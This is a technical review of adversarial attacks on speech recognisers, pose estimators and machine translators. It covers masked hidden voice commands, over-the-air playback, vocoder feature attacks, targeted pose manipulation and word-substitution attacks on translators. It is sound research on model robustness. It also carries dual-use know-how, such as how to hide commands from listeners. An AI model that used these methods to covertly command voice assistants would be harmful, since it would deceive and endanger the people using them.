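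Asking listeners about background noise comes closest to a real attack, since a victim has no original to compare with, but listeners will miss anything they take for the normal sound of a recording. Asking whether two recordings are identical can reveal any difference, but a listener in doubt can say yes. Asking which one sounds more natural forces a choice, so even a faint hunch can affect the answer.

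A rough correction for guessing assumes that listeners who hear a difference always pick the original and the others guess. On that assumption, a preference of 66% means that they heard a difference in 32% of the pairs. Correcting the answers to the other two questions for the errors people made on unaltered recordings gives only 5% for background noise and 11% for identity. Qin and colleagues call the identity question the hardest test, but their masked examples did worst on the question about naturalness. These results suggest that people who hear a masked recording alone rarely suspect anything, but a careful listener who can compare it with the original can sometimes tell the difference.

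Cisse and colleagues reported an even better result two years earlier with the Houdini attack. They gave about 100 people an ABX test on 100 altered recordings, with at least nine people per recording, and 53.73% of the answers were correct. They concluded that people could not reliably tell the altered recordings from the originals. But if the 900 or more answers were independent, guessing would produce a score this high only about once in 80 tests, so listeners probably sometimes heard a difference. Cisse and colleagues don't say which of their perturbation strengths they tested, and the strongest was six times the weakest. An ABX test can detect any kind of difference, including ones that nobody would call noise, but the listener has to remember two sounds while hearing a third.

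The first of two tests by Schönherr and colleagues checked whether people still heard the same words in the altered recordings. Twenty-two people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody transcribed the hidden command. This is good evidence that the words remained intelligible, but it doesn't show that the changes were inaudible, since a person can understand every word through a loud hiss.

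In the second, 30 people, three of whom the study later excluded, rated altered versions of nine recordings from 0 to 100 against the original. These ratings measure how much worse a version sounds, even when everyone notices the change. Masked versions scored significantly higher than unmasked ones but usually lower than the original. Listeners often rated masked versions close to the original for only one recording, of twittering birds. Qin and colleagues describe this earlier attack as work towards less perceptible examples, but say they could not compare their results with it directly because it targets a different kind of recogniser.

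Transcription can also understate how much people understand. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) tested synthetic voice commands from an earlier study that had removed the features the recogniser didn't need. The commands sounded like noise, and none of the listeners in the earlier study could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone instead asked people to choose between two answers, in five experiments with 100 participants each.

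| Task | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two sounds is speech and which is speech played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single sound is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, seeing the options only after hearing the phrase | 67.8% |
| Solve a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Solving the sum requires understanding nearly every word, so people had understood much more than they could write down. These commands were distorted speech, whereas a perturbation computed from gradients need not contain any speech. When Schönherr and colleagues played their perturbations without the original recording, nobody recognised words in them. However, they only asked for free transcription, and with the distorted commands that kind of test had missed much of what people understood.

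### Loudspeakers and rooms

In the attacks described so far, the recogniser receives the altered file directly, but an attacker who wants to reach a voice assistant has to play the file through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker and the assistant's microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the walls add echoes. A perturbation that only just fools the recogniser is unlikely to still work after these changes.

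Qin and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms. The simulator computes the echoes that a single click would produce in a room of a given size, then applies them to the whole recording. Neither their masked examples nor those made with Carlini and Wagner's method ever produced the target sentence in these simulated rooms.

To make a perturbation robust, Qin and colleagues optimized it using the room simulator. At every step they picked rooms at random and computed the gradient through the simulated echoes. Later in the search, they counted the attack as successful only if it worked in ten random rooms at once. They also raised the norm bound by 300 or 400 on the 16-bit scale. In 100 rooms that the attack had not used, these examples produced the exact target 63% and 65% of the time. Adding the masking loss lowered that to 50%, and this step worked for only 81% of the examples because the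 others lost their robustness during it.

| Recording | Right sentence in simulated rooms | Heard noise | Picked the original as more natural | Judged different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31% | 6% | – | – |
| Robust | 63% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Robust and masked | 50% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The simulated rooms made Lingvo so inaccurate that it transcribed unaltered recordings correctly less often than it transcribed altered ones as the attacker intended. Listeners reported noise in only 6% of the unaltered recordings, compared with 19% in the first study. Qin and colleagues suggest that the altered recordings were now so noisy that the clean ones stood out.

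Adversarial images do not do much better than adversarial speech in the physical world. Qin and colleagues point out that an adversarial image needs over 16 times as much distortion to work there as it does in a file, and that nobody had made a completely imperceptible one that did. Since both kinds of attack are harder in the physical world, this difficulty is a poor argument that speech is harder to attack than images.

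In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played adversarial recordings through a small portable loudspeaker into a laptop's microphone. His attack ran every step through more than 700 simulated rooms, filtered out frequencies that cheap loudspeakers and microphones handle badly, and shifted the recording in time at random. Without masking, none of ten playbacks produced the exact target, though only 44% of the words were wrong. With a small weight on masking, four of ten playbacks succeeded and the word error rate fell to 9%. Without the room simulation, both versions failed completely.

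Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack, but it didn't. He raised the weight on masking only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room, so the search for the masked version took 11.5 hours instead of one, and the extra time may have mattered more than the masking. The perturbation still sounded like noise. He had aimed for a weight of 1 but stopped at 0.15 because the number of iterations grew exponentially with the weight. The paper has no formal listening study, and ten playbacks of one recording are a small sample.

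MP3 compression poses a similar problem for a masked perturbation because it discards the parts of a recording that people can't hear, which is where the attacker has hidden the perturbation. When Schönherr and colleagues converted some of their examples to MP3, Kaldi no longer output the target correctly, but it did not recover the original sentence either.

Some attackers no longer try to make their changes inaudible. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the components that turn speech into discrete units for a language model. The attack uses masking, but its noise is about as loud as a typical café or street. Listeners rated the sound quality at 3.01, and the paper cites 3 as the limit of acceptable noise. According to the paper, the attack is meant to leave the recording usable, not to be truly imperceptible. Of the qualities that make an adversarial example good, it keeps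 naturalness and content but gives up concealment. That may be enough for a recording that people expect to be noisy.

### Altering the voice instead of adding noise

All of these attacks add something to the waveform. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, change the speech itself. Their attack passes the recording through WavLM, a network that turns each short frame of speech into a list of features describing how it sounds. It changes the features slightly, then feeds them to a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from such features:

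x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most 10% of ‖E(x)‖

Here E is the feature network and V is the vocoder. The attack adjusts δ to make the correct transcript less likely, using gradients that run back through the recogniser and the vocoder. Because the vocoder generates all of the sound, there is no separate layer of noise on top of the voice. But the voice itself may flutter when the features jump from frame to frame, or have too much energy at high frequencies, so the loss includes a penalty for each fault. Making one example takes about ten seconds.

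The attack is untargeted, so it only has to cause errors, which is far easier than making the recogniser output an exact sentence. On a small Whisper model, it raised the word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. When Liao and colleagues switched off the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the rate was only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone does not explain the increase.

The next table compares the attack with PGD and VMI-FGSM, two iterative attacks on the waveform. VMI-FGSM is a variant of PGD that transfers better. DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS are programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording's quality, and higher scores mean better sound. The hardened model is the same Whisper model after training on adversarial examples.

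| Recording | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS | WER, ordinary model | WER, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| Altered features | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 | 75.4% | 71.3% |

The quality scores make the new attack look slightly better than it is by comparison. For each attack, Liao and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept all three scores at 2.5 or higher, which favored noisier waveform attacks. The last column is more informative because it shows that training on waveform perturbations gave the model substantial protection against other waveform perturbations but almost none against altered features.

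Examples made with only the small Whisper model also transferred to other models, causing word error rates of 53% on a large Whisper model, 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. The attacks described earlier transferred much less well, but they had to produce an exact sentence, while here any wrong words count. In a test with 100 sentences from three speakers, the attack also worked when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a smartphone's microphone. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings played the same way. Liao and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, and it used only a few devices in an indoor setting.

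In the study by Liao and colleagues, ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs of original and altered recordings to be indistinguishable. When they heard altered recordings alone, they found no noticeable distortion in 92%. They could also follow the speech, typing it out with a word error rate of 5.47%. The 86% is higher than the 76% that Qin and colleagues reported for masked examples, but Qin's listeners called even two copies of the same recording identical only 85% of the time. Liao and colleagues give no such baseline, so it is unclear how lenient their listeners were.

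WavLM's features describe the speaker's voice as well as the words, so changing them could make a person sound like somebody else, and a listener who knows the speaker might notice. Liao and colleagues did not test this. They show that one altered recording kept its pitch contour and that its pattern of energy over time and frequency had a correlation of 0.97 with the original's. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the speaker still sounds like the same person.

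Ordinary waveform attacks can make a speaker harder to identify, at least for a machine. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of 109 speakers to make DeepSpeech output 16 target sentences. They then tested the recordings on two speaker-verification systems, set to accept one impostor in a thousand. Both systems still matched every altered recording to its speaker when the target was "yes" or "open the door". They matched 97% and 98% of recordings when it was "call emergency services", and between 44% and 75% with the longest targets.

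Longer targets also tended to need louder perturbations. At an SNR of about 15 dB, the match rate for two of the longest fell below 53%, so noise may have caused much of the loss by interfering with the verification systems. But Dar and colleagues found some loss for complex targets even at about 40 dB, and greater loss for sentences full of sounds like "sh" and "j" than for those rich in vowels. They did not ask people whether the voices still sounded like the same speakers.

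## Why pose estimators take more effort to fool

Pose estimators and image classifiers both take images as input, so a small change in pixel brightness should be equally hard to see in either case. If attacks on pose estimators need larger perturbations or more computation, the cause must be the model and its output, or how researchers measure the damage.

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. They attacked DeepPose, which computes coordinates directly, and five heatmap models. Three of the heatmap models were stacked hourglasses, one with an added attention mechanism. The other two were Chained-Prediction, which uses each joint it locates to find the next, and DLCM (deeply learned compositional model), which also predicts bones and larger body parts. The pictures came from MPII and from COCO, a large general collection of photographs, and the bounds on the perturbations ranged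 from a quarter of a brightness level to 32 levels. Because the models differ in accuracy on unaltered pictures, they report relative PCKh, the percentage of a model's original score that remains under attack.

### Moving a coordinate and moving a peak

A direct-regression model outputs two coordinates for each joint, and both vary smoothly with the input, so each small step along the gradient makes some progress. If one step moves the predicted left elbow by 3 pixels, ten steps may move it by 30, which is the full PCKh tolerance for a 60-pixel head.

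A heatmap model learns to output a bump around each joint. At a distance of d cells from the joint, the ideal value is

G(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²)

With σ = 1, the target heatmap value is 1 at the joint, 0.61 in the next cell, 0.01 three cells away and practically zero beyond that. If a picture 256 pixels wide produces a heatmap 64 cells wide, each cell covers 4 pixels, so the attacker has to move the peak by eight cells to get outside a tolerance of 30 pixels. To do that, the attacker has to lower the old bump and raise a new one from nothing, and the predicted position doesn't change until the new bump is higher. An attack on the squared-error training loss can also waste effort on raising the whole background.

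The peak can't move unless at least one cell changes by half the gap between the highest value and its rival. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, prove a related condition that guarantees the peak stays in place. They also describe two situations in which it moves easily. First, neighbouring cells have similar values, so a slight disturbance can shift the peak by one cell, though that wouldn't affect the PCKh score. Second, the heatmap for a difficult picture may already have two peaks of similar height, so a slight change makes the prediction jump from one to the other. They tested hand pose estimation under ordinary disturbances such as blur and snow, not attacks.

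Shah and colleagues compared the two designs by building both on ResNet, a standard network for extracting image features. Both models lost most of their accuracy after ten attack steps at a bound of 8 levels, but the heatmap model kept 17.3% of its PCKh, while DeepPose kept 6.8%. Their DeepPose was pretrained on ImageNet and this heatmap model was not. Pretraining made the heatmap model even more robust, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

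They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a heatmap's peak always lies inside the picture, whereas computed coordinates can land anywhere. This can't matter much for PCKh, which treats a joint 40 pixels off the same as one 400 pixels off. Second, the loss on heatmaps is less closely tied to PCKh than the loss on coordinates is. That is a weakness of the attack, and an attacker with a better loss would do more damage to the same network, as the Houdini loss did on an hourglass model.

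The perturbations suggest a reason that lies in the model. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any picture. With the contrast turned up, the patterns for heatmap models show limbs, heads and shoulders scattered across the image, while the pattern for DeepPose shows no body parts. An attacker seems to need something like a faint arm in the new place to move a heatmap's elbow peak. Attacked hourglass models also tend to output plausible poses, whereas DeepPose produced some that no human body could adopt.

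None of these experiments can prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed where another failed. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, try to prove safety for a defined set of images. They take a photograph, several perturbed versions of it and all blends of these, and compute a set that contains every heatmap the model could output for them. An optimiser then searches that set for heatmaps whose peaks put the keypoints outside an allowed region. If it finds none, none of the images can push the keypoints outside that region. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps that the model never outputs. The allowed region covers all the keypoints together, which let the method certify models under strict error limits where checking each keypoint separately failed.

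### One step, ten steps and a hundred

Shah and colleagues' main evidence that pose estimators resist attack is the number of steps their attacks needed. The table gives their approximate results for untargeted attacks with a bound of 8 levels.

| Steps | PCKh remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% (most resistant model) |
| 10 | 20% (most resistant model) |
| 100 | under 5% (all models) |

For a classifier, Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives ten steps at this bound. The straight-line argument from speech also applies here, since a gradient computed at the original picture is a poor guide to a distant goal such as building a new peak. But a hundred steps is few compared with the 5,000 iterations Qin and colleagues used for each masked speech recording.

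A universal perturbation is a single pattern applied to every picture, so the attacker doesn't need a hundred steps for each one. At a bound of 16 levels, one pattern per model reduced PCKh on new pictures to 9.9% of its original value on average, while attacks computed separately for each picture reduced it to about 8%. A pattern computed from 2,500 training pictures, a tenth of the full set, reduced it to 18%. The work of attacking a heatmap model can thus largely be reused on new pictures, which would make sense if the perturbation works by scattering false limbs.

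Shah and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare 31 altered pictures with the originals and rate each difference as imperceptible, perceptible but not annoying, or annoying. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how likely a random viewer is to notice the change in a random picture.

| Largest change (of 255 levels) | Chance of noticing it | Chance of finding it annoying |
|---|---|---|
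| 1 or 2 | 1% | almost none |
| 4 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 48% | 10% |
| 16 | 78% | 25% |

The estimates assume that ratings on a three-point scale follow a normal distribution, which is crude. Viewers also saw the original next to the altered picture, and would probably have noticed less without it. Still, viewers can notice an attack at 8 levels. Pose attacks can be subtler. The Houdini attack reduced PCKh to nearly zero with a root-mean-square change of only about 1.2 levels. In that experiment, the attack needed extra computation but no visible perturbation.

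### Making the network output a chosen pose

Poses have no equivalent of a classifier's least likely label, so Shah and colleagues chose a random pose from another picture as the target, requiring every joint to be outside the tolerance around the corresponding joint in the original. A targeted attack has to make the loss for this pose small, while an untargeted attack can change the image in any direction that makes the prediction worse. The best step size for targeted attacks was therefore smaller, at roughly one brightness level instead of three or four. With 100 steps and perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels, the networks placed about 90% of joints where the attacker wanted them.

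The choice of loss also made a large difference. An attack on only the last stage of a stacked hourglass has to overcome the correct heatmaps from earlier stages. When Shah and colleagues attacked every stage, the share of joints predicted at the attacker's target positions rose from 66% to 81% for a model with two hourglasses and from 61% to 73% for one with eight.

Cisse and colleagues made a pose estimator swap its outputs for pairs of pictures. With a perturbation too faint to see, the network output a lying pose for a picture of someone standing, and a standing pose for a picture of someone lying down. The same method had failed to make a speech recogniser output an exact sentence. One likely reason is that each joint has its own heatmap, in which the attacker can specify the desired peak directly, and the PCKh metric counts a joint as correct if it is close enough to the target. A transcription,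 by contrast, has to match the target sentence in every letter, after a decoder has chosen among many possible alignments.

A successful targeted attack can leave traces of the true pose in the heatmaps. Shah and colleagues compared the heatmaps of an eight-stage hourglass network with ideal bumps centred on the network's own predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 0.00064 for unaltered pictures, 0.00090 after untargeted attacks and 0.00102 after targeted ones. The targeted figure was highest because many heatmaps contained two bumps, one at the target and a leftover one at the true joint. Otherwise the bumps looked so normal that Shah and colleagues didn't consider their shape a reliable way to detect an attack.

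### Some joints are easier to move than others

A single PCKh figure hides large differences between body parts. The table shows averages over six models under iterative attacks. A high figure in the second column means that the attack had little effect on the joint, while a high figure in the third means that the attacker controlled the joint.

| Joint | Relative PCKh, untargeted | Joints at their target, targeted |
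|---|---|---|
| Neck | 35.4% | 69% |
| Head | 23.6% | 52% |
| Shoulder | 20.0% | 69% |
| Elbow | 12.8% | 62% |
| Wrist | 12.2% | 51% |
| Knee | 5.5% | 64% |
| Ankle | 4.8% | 56% |
| Hip | 3.1% | 82% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the resistance of the head and neck to the cropping of training pictures around the person, which usually puts the head in a similar place. Arms and legs appear all over the picture, so training does less to steer a network away from unusual positions for them. But this doesn't explain why it is so easy to shift the predicted position of the hip, which is near the middle of most crops.

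The joints also rank differently in the two columns. The neck is the hardest joint to dislodge but one of the easier ones to move to a chosen place. Perhaps the targets for trunk joints are nearby, because the positions of these joints vary less from person to person, while the target for a wrist can be far away.

The heatmap design doesn't protect every joint. Under attack, DeepPose, which uses direct regression, kept 18% of its accuracy on the neck, while the eight-stage hourglass, which uses heatmaps, kept 46%. On the hip, they kept 4.4% and 3.0%. An attacker who only needs to make a standing person appear to bend at the waist might find the heatmap model no harder to fool.

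### Body structure, scale and the error measure

Shah and colleagues think that knowledge of the human skeleton makes a model more robust. DLCM, which learns how body parts fit together, kept 21.6% of its PCKh after ten attack steps at 8 levels, more than the plain hourglass models did. Two of their other results count against this. The simple ResNet heatmap model with ImageNet training was almost as robust as DLCM, although it has no explicit model of the body. And Chained-Prediction, which does use the relations between joints, was the least robust heatmap model. In Chained-Prediction, a wrong shoulder can lead to a wrong elbow and then a wrong wrist, so building in structure may also let errors spread.

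Another proposed cause is multi-scale processing. The repeated shrinking and expanding in a stacked hourglass might disrupt a perturbation tuned to fine detail. Eight hourglasses did resist better than two, keeping 18.5% of PCKh compared with 15.6%, but they also make a much larger network. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) found in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* that pose estimators cope better with ordinary noise, blur and bad weather as their capacity grows, so size alone could account for the gain. Size can't fully explain resistance to attack, though, since DLCM has only five hourglasses. Heatmaps and ImageNet training are the best-supported explanations, because Shah and colleagues varied each of them in otherwise similar networks.

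The comparison with other tasks is even weaker. Shah and colleagues note that a single-step attack lowered pose estimators' scores by about 30%, whereas an earlier study of semantic segmentation reported a drop of about 80%. That study used different networks and images, and scored the networks by the overlap between predicted and true regions, which falls with every mislabelled pixel. PCKh falls only when a predicted joint moves outside the tolerance. Shah and colleagues concede that this more lenient measure explains part of the difference. Early attacks on segmentation also used poorly suited losses, so neither figure reliably measures what the networks can withstand.

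Cisse and colleagues' experiments allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because they used the same two kinds of loss to attack pose estimation and segmentation, and measured the perturbations the same way. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel when half the joints were correct or the segmentation score was half its original value. For targeted attacks, "correct" means matching the attacker's target.

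| Attack | Pose estimation | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, training loss | 0.0048 | 0.0037 |
| Untargeted, Houdini | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Targeted, training loss | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |
| Targeted, Houdini | 0.0049 | 0.0054 |

Untargeted attacks needed perturbations 30% to 42% larger for pose estimation than for segmentation, but targeted attacks needed smaller ones. The halfway points of the two tasks' scores are not equivalent, so differences of this size are hard to interpret and give little support to the idea that pose estimation is much harder to fool.

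### Pictures with several people

Everything so far concerns a picture cropped to one person. Systems for several people are either top-down or bottom-up. A top-down system first runs a person detector, then estimates a pose inside each box the detector finds. A bottom-up system finds all the joints in the picture at once, then groups them into people.

Researchers score pose estimators by average precision, which is based on object keypoint similarity (OKS), the pose similarity score that guided Mroczek and Kepski's query attack. OKS adjusts for the person's size. A predicted person counts as correct if the OKS exceeds a threshold, and the final score is the average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Vision-based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning*). Predicting people who aren't there also lowers the final score.

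Shah and colleagues attacked one system of each kind on 1,000 COCO pictures. For the top-down system, they attacked only the person detector. The table shows how much of the original average precision remained.

| Largest change (of 255 levels) | Bottom-up, one step | Bottom-up, ten steps | Top-down, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 82% | 49% | 88% |
| 1 | 67% | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 59% | 3% | 30% |
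| 8 | 52% | 0.7% | 7% |

Ten attack steps almost completely disabled the bottom-up system with a change of 1 level, which almost nobody in the viewer study would notice. This is close to the standard set by image classifiers. The attacker can also make a pose estimator detect people who aren't there, because the number of people has no limit. At 8 levels, the bottom-up system found about 119 people per picture instead of two, and both systems found human skeletons in a photograph of giraffes. The stricter score and these false detections both contribute to the system's failure, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

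Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks*, later attacked the same bottom-up model, HigherHRNet, with much less success. They also used ten iterations, with a bound of 16 levels, and the model kept 69% to 74% of its average precision, compared with 0.4% in Shah and colleagues' attack at that bound. Shah and colleagues attacked both the heatmaps and the values that the model uses to group joints into people, whereas Liu and colleagues describe losses on heatmaps and joints only, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The two results differ by a factor of more than 150 at the same nominal bound, so a single robustness figure means little without the details of the attack.

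Liu and colleagues' method changes only about 4% of the pixels. It chooses them for their influence on the loss and, optionally, for being in busy areas where changes are hard to see. Limiting the attack to so few pixels roughly halved its effect. HigherHRNet's average precision fell from 0.671 to 0.605, compared with 0.537 when the attack could change 38% of the pixels.

### Transformer models

Newer pose estimators often use a transformer, a network in which attention relates distant parts of the picture to each other, but heatmaps are still in use. *Transformers with Joint Tokens and Local-Global Attention for Efficient Human Pose Estimation* (2025) favours them over direct regression for their accuracy.

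Liu and colleagues expected ViTPose, a transformer model, to resist the older iterative attacks, but its average precision fell from 0.693 to 0.444, a larger relative drop than for either of their other models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the stated bound of 16 levels of change per pixel would keep the peak signal-to-noise ratio at or above 24 decibels, and they report about 17 for ViTPose. Either the perturbation exceeded the bound or something else, such as resizing, also altered the images.

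Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LatentStealth*, attacked SMPLer-X, a family of transformer models that reconstruct the whole body in three dimensions, including hands and face. Their attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and adds slight noise to the compressed version. The difference between the rebuilt image and the original is the starting perturbation. Three gradient steps then increase the error in the predicted body while a penalty keeps the perturbation small. Li and colleagues say the attacker sees only the model's output, but these steps use gradients through the model, so the attack is white-box.

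The table gives the results for the largest SMPLer-X model. The error is the average distance between points on the predicted and true body surfaces.

| Picture | Average error | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 41 mm | – |
| Strongest random noise tested | 47 mm | – |
| Single-step attack | 58 mm | 27 dB |
| 20-step attack | 60 mm | 25 dB |
| LatentStealth | 89 mm | 47 dB |

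A ratio of 47 decibels corresponds to an average change of about one brightness level, so an almost invisible perturbation more than doubled the error. The two standard attacks look suspiciously weak by comparison, and Li and colleagues may not have tuned them well. On three of the four sizes of SMPLer-X, 20 steps did less damage than one, and on an older model neither attack had any real effect. The single-step result is still useful for judging PCKh. It added 17 millimetres of error, and because PCKh tolerates errors of up to half a head, which is much more than that, it could miss most of this damage.

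### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can try a perturbation made for another model. Shah and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels, and found that they transferred best between networks of similar design. When the perturbation was made for an eight-stage hourglass, related heatmap models kept 42% to 52% of their PCKh, while Chained-Prediction kept 78% and DeepPose kept 74%.

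The alternative is to query the target, as Mroczek and Kepski did. Their attack compares each prediction with the one for the unaltered frame, so the attacker doesn't have to know the true pose. Because the input is video, the attack also carries most of each frame's perturbation over to the next.

The attack did moderate damage. It lowered the average OKS of a top-down system built on ResNet-50 from 0.74 to 0.60, while random noise under the same limit lowered it to 0.69. To find out which part of the system had failed, Mroczek and Kepski repeated the test with person boxes that the attack couldn't affect.

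| Source of the person boxes | Loss of OKS, ResNet-50 | Loss of OKS, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector run on the attacked frame | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector run on the original frame | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Correct boxes from the dataset | 0.041 | 0.071 |

Giving the pose network the correct bounding boxes removes between 50% and 70% of the damage. Most of the damage to the ResNet-50 system came from the person detector, while for MobileNetV2, errors in placing the joints contributed nearly as much as the detector did. The attack also works on systems without a separate detector, two of which lost 0.08 and 0.12.

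Mroczek and Kepski then passed the poses to a program that recognises sports actions. With the ResNet-50 system, the attack lowered the program's accuracy from 79% to 73%, while random noise lowered it only to 78%. With the smaller of the two single-stage systems, the attack lowered it from 72% to 58%, but random noise alone caused about half of that loss, lowering it to 65%. The videos in which the recognised action changed had less accurate pose estimates even before the attack.

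## Why small changes to a sentence are hard to find

An attacker can change every pixel of a picture or every sample of a recording by a tiny amount, but machine translators take text, which doesn't allow tiny changes. A pixel can go from 100 to 101, while "boat" can only become another word or a misspelling. Picture files are discrete too, with 256 levels per pixel value, but rounding a perturbation to whole levels moves a value by at most half a level. Rounding to the nearest word can move the input much further.

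### Between two words

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding. The attacker therefore knows which way to move each embedding, but there may be no word in that direction.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the vocabulary contained "boat" at (0, 0), "ship" at (−1, 0) and "lawyer" at (4, 3). The gradient at "boat" is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 0.3 leads to (0.18, 0.24), which is not a word, and rounding to the nearest word returns the attacker to "boat". The same happens with any step shorter than about 2.6. Longer steps round to "lawyer", which is five units from "boat". "Ship" is only one unit away but lies the other way, so no step along the gradient produces a small change that helps the attacker.

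Real embeddings have several hundred dimensions, which leaves even more empty space between words. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to force chosen keywords into the output of a news summarisation model by optimising the word vectors freely and rounding them to the nearest real words only at the end. This method failed on all 100 inputs. They explain that the nearest real word can be far from the optimiser's solution.

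### Ranking the possible replacements

Trying every possible replacement is feasible only when a single word is changed. With a vocabulary of 40,000, a 20-word sentence allows 20 × 39,999 ≈ 800,000 one-word substitutions. Replacing three words allows 1,140 choices of positions and 40,000³ choices of words, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations. A computer that translates 1,000 sentences per second would need 13 minutes to try every one-word substitution and over two million years to try every three-word substitution.

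The gradient offers a shortcut. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, choose the position i and the new word ŵ that maximise

(ŵ − wᵢ)ᵀ ∇L_adv

where wᵢ is the embedding of the current word, ŵ that of its replacement, and ∇L_adv the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to wᵢ. The product estimates how much the loss would rise. In the example, "ship" scores −1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6 and "lawyer" scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. One gradient computation and a matrix multiplication score all 800,000 substitutions, and since every candidate is a real word, the attacker doesn't have to round anything.

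The loss is

L_adv = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where x̂ is the altered sentence and yₜ the t-th word of the correct translation. Each term is the log-probability of a mistake at one word, assuming that the translator got all the earlier words right. Like the better segmentation losses, it puts most weight on the parts of the output that are still correct.

To change several words, the attacker can search greedily, making the best single substitution and recomputing the gradient before choosing the next. Three substitutions then take three gradient computations, but the search can miss substitutions that work only in combination.

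The estimate is also unreliable for distant words. The gradient gives the slope at "boat", and the score of 4.8 for "lawyer" is accurate only if the slope stays the same for five units. In a real translator the slope changes along the way, so the loss may rise much less or even fall. The rule also tends to favour distant words, because a longer move in the same direction gets a higher score. Michel and colleagues address this by allowing only a word's ten nearest neighbours as replacements, which also makes the sentence more likely to keep its meaning.

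In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) changed one letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in the loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, so the estimates sort the candidate changes roughly but leave many in the wrong order.

### When an edit changes the word pieces

An attack may replace one word piece with another, but the attacker has to submit ordinary text, which the translator may split into different pieces. The model then receives vectors that the attack never tested. Michel and colleagues therefore join the pieces and split the text again after an attack. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, also split the text again before measuring their results.

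Swapping word pieces can produce strings that aren't words. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023), one attack on the sentence "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" changed "gallon" to "ormoneon", and the translator output the Russian word for "hormone". Another attack changed it to "gall on", which the translator still translated as "gallon".

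A typo can change the pieces even more. A translation model might store "tomorrow" as one piece but split "tommorow" into "tom", "mor" and "ow". The two spellings look nearly the same to a reader, but the model receives three unrelated vectors instead of one. Misspellings are the closest equivalent in text to a small perturbation with a large effect.

### Seq2Sick

To avoid the failure of rounding at the end, Cheng and colleagues round after every step. Their attack, Seq2Sick, looks for changes δᵢ to the word embeddings xᵢ that

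minimise L(x + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖₂

subject to every xᵢ + δᵢ being the embedding of a real word. The first term is low when the output is what the attacker wants. The second, called a group lasso, pushes most of the δᵢ to exactly zero, so most words stay the same. An ordinary squared penalty would instead spread small changes over the whole sentence, and rounding would then replace most of the words. The third term keeps the search close to real words, so that rounding does less harm.

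To insert a keyword into the translation, the attack compares the keyword's score at each position with the highest score of any other word, then targets the position where the keyword is closest to having the top score. With several keywords, it skips positions that one of them already occupies, so that it doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German translator built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The 500 test sentences averaged 11.5 words.

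| Goal | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No word of the translation stays in its place | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| Insert one chosen word | 100% | 1.8 |
| Insert two chosen words | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Insert three chosen words | 69.6% | 5.3 |

They left out the easiest goal, any change in the translation, because their method could always achieve it. The goal in the first row is easier than it sounds. In one successful example, both translations contain the German word for "water", but it appears one place later in the second.

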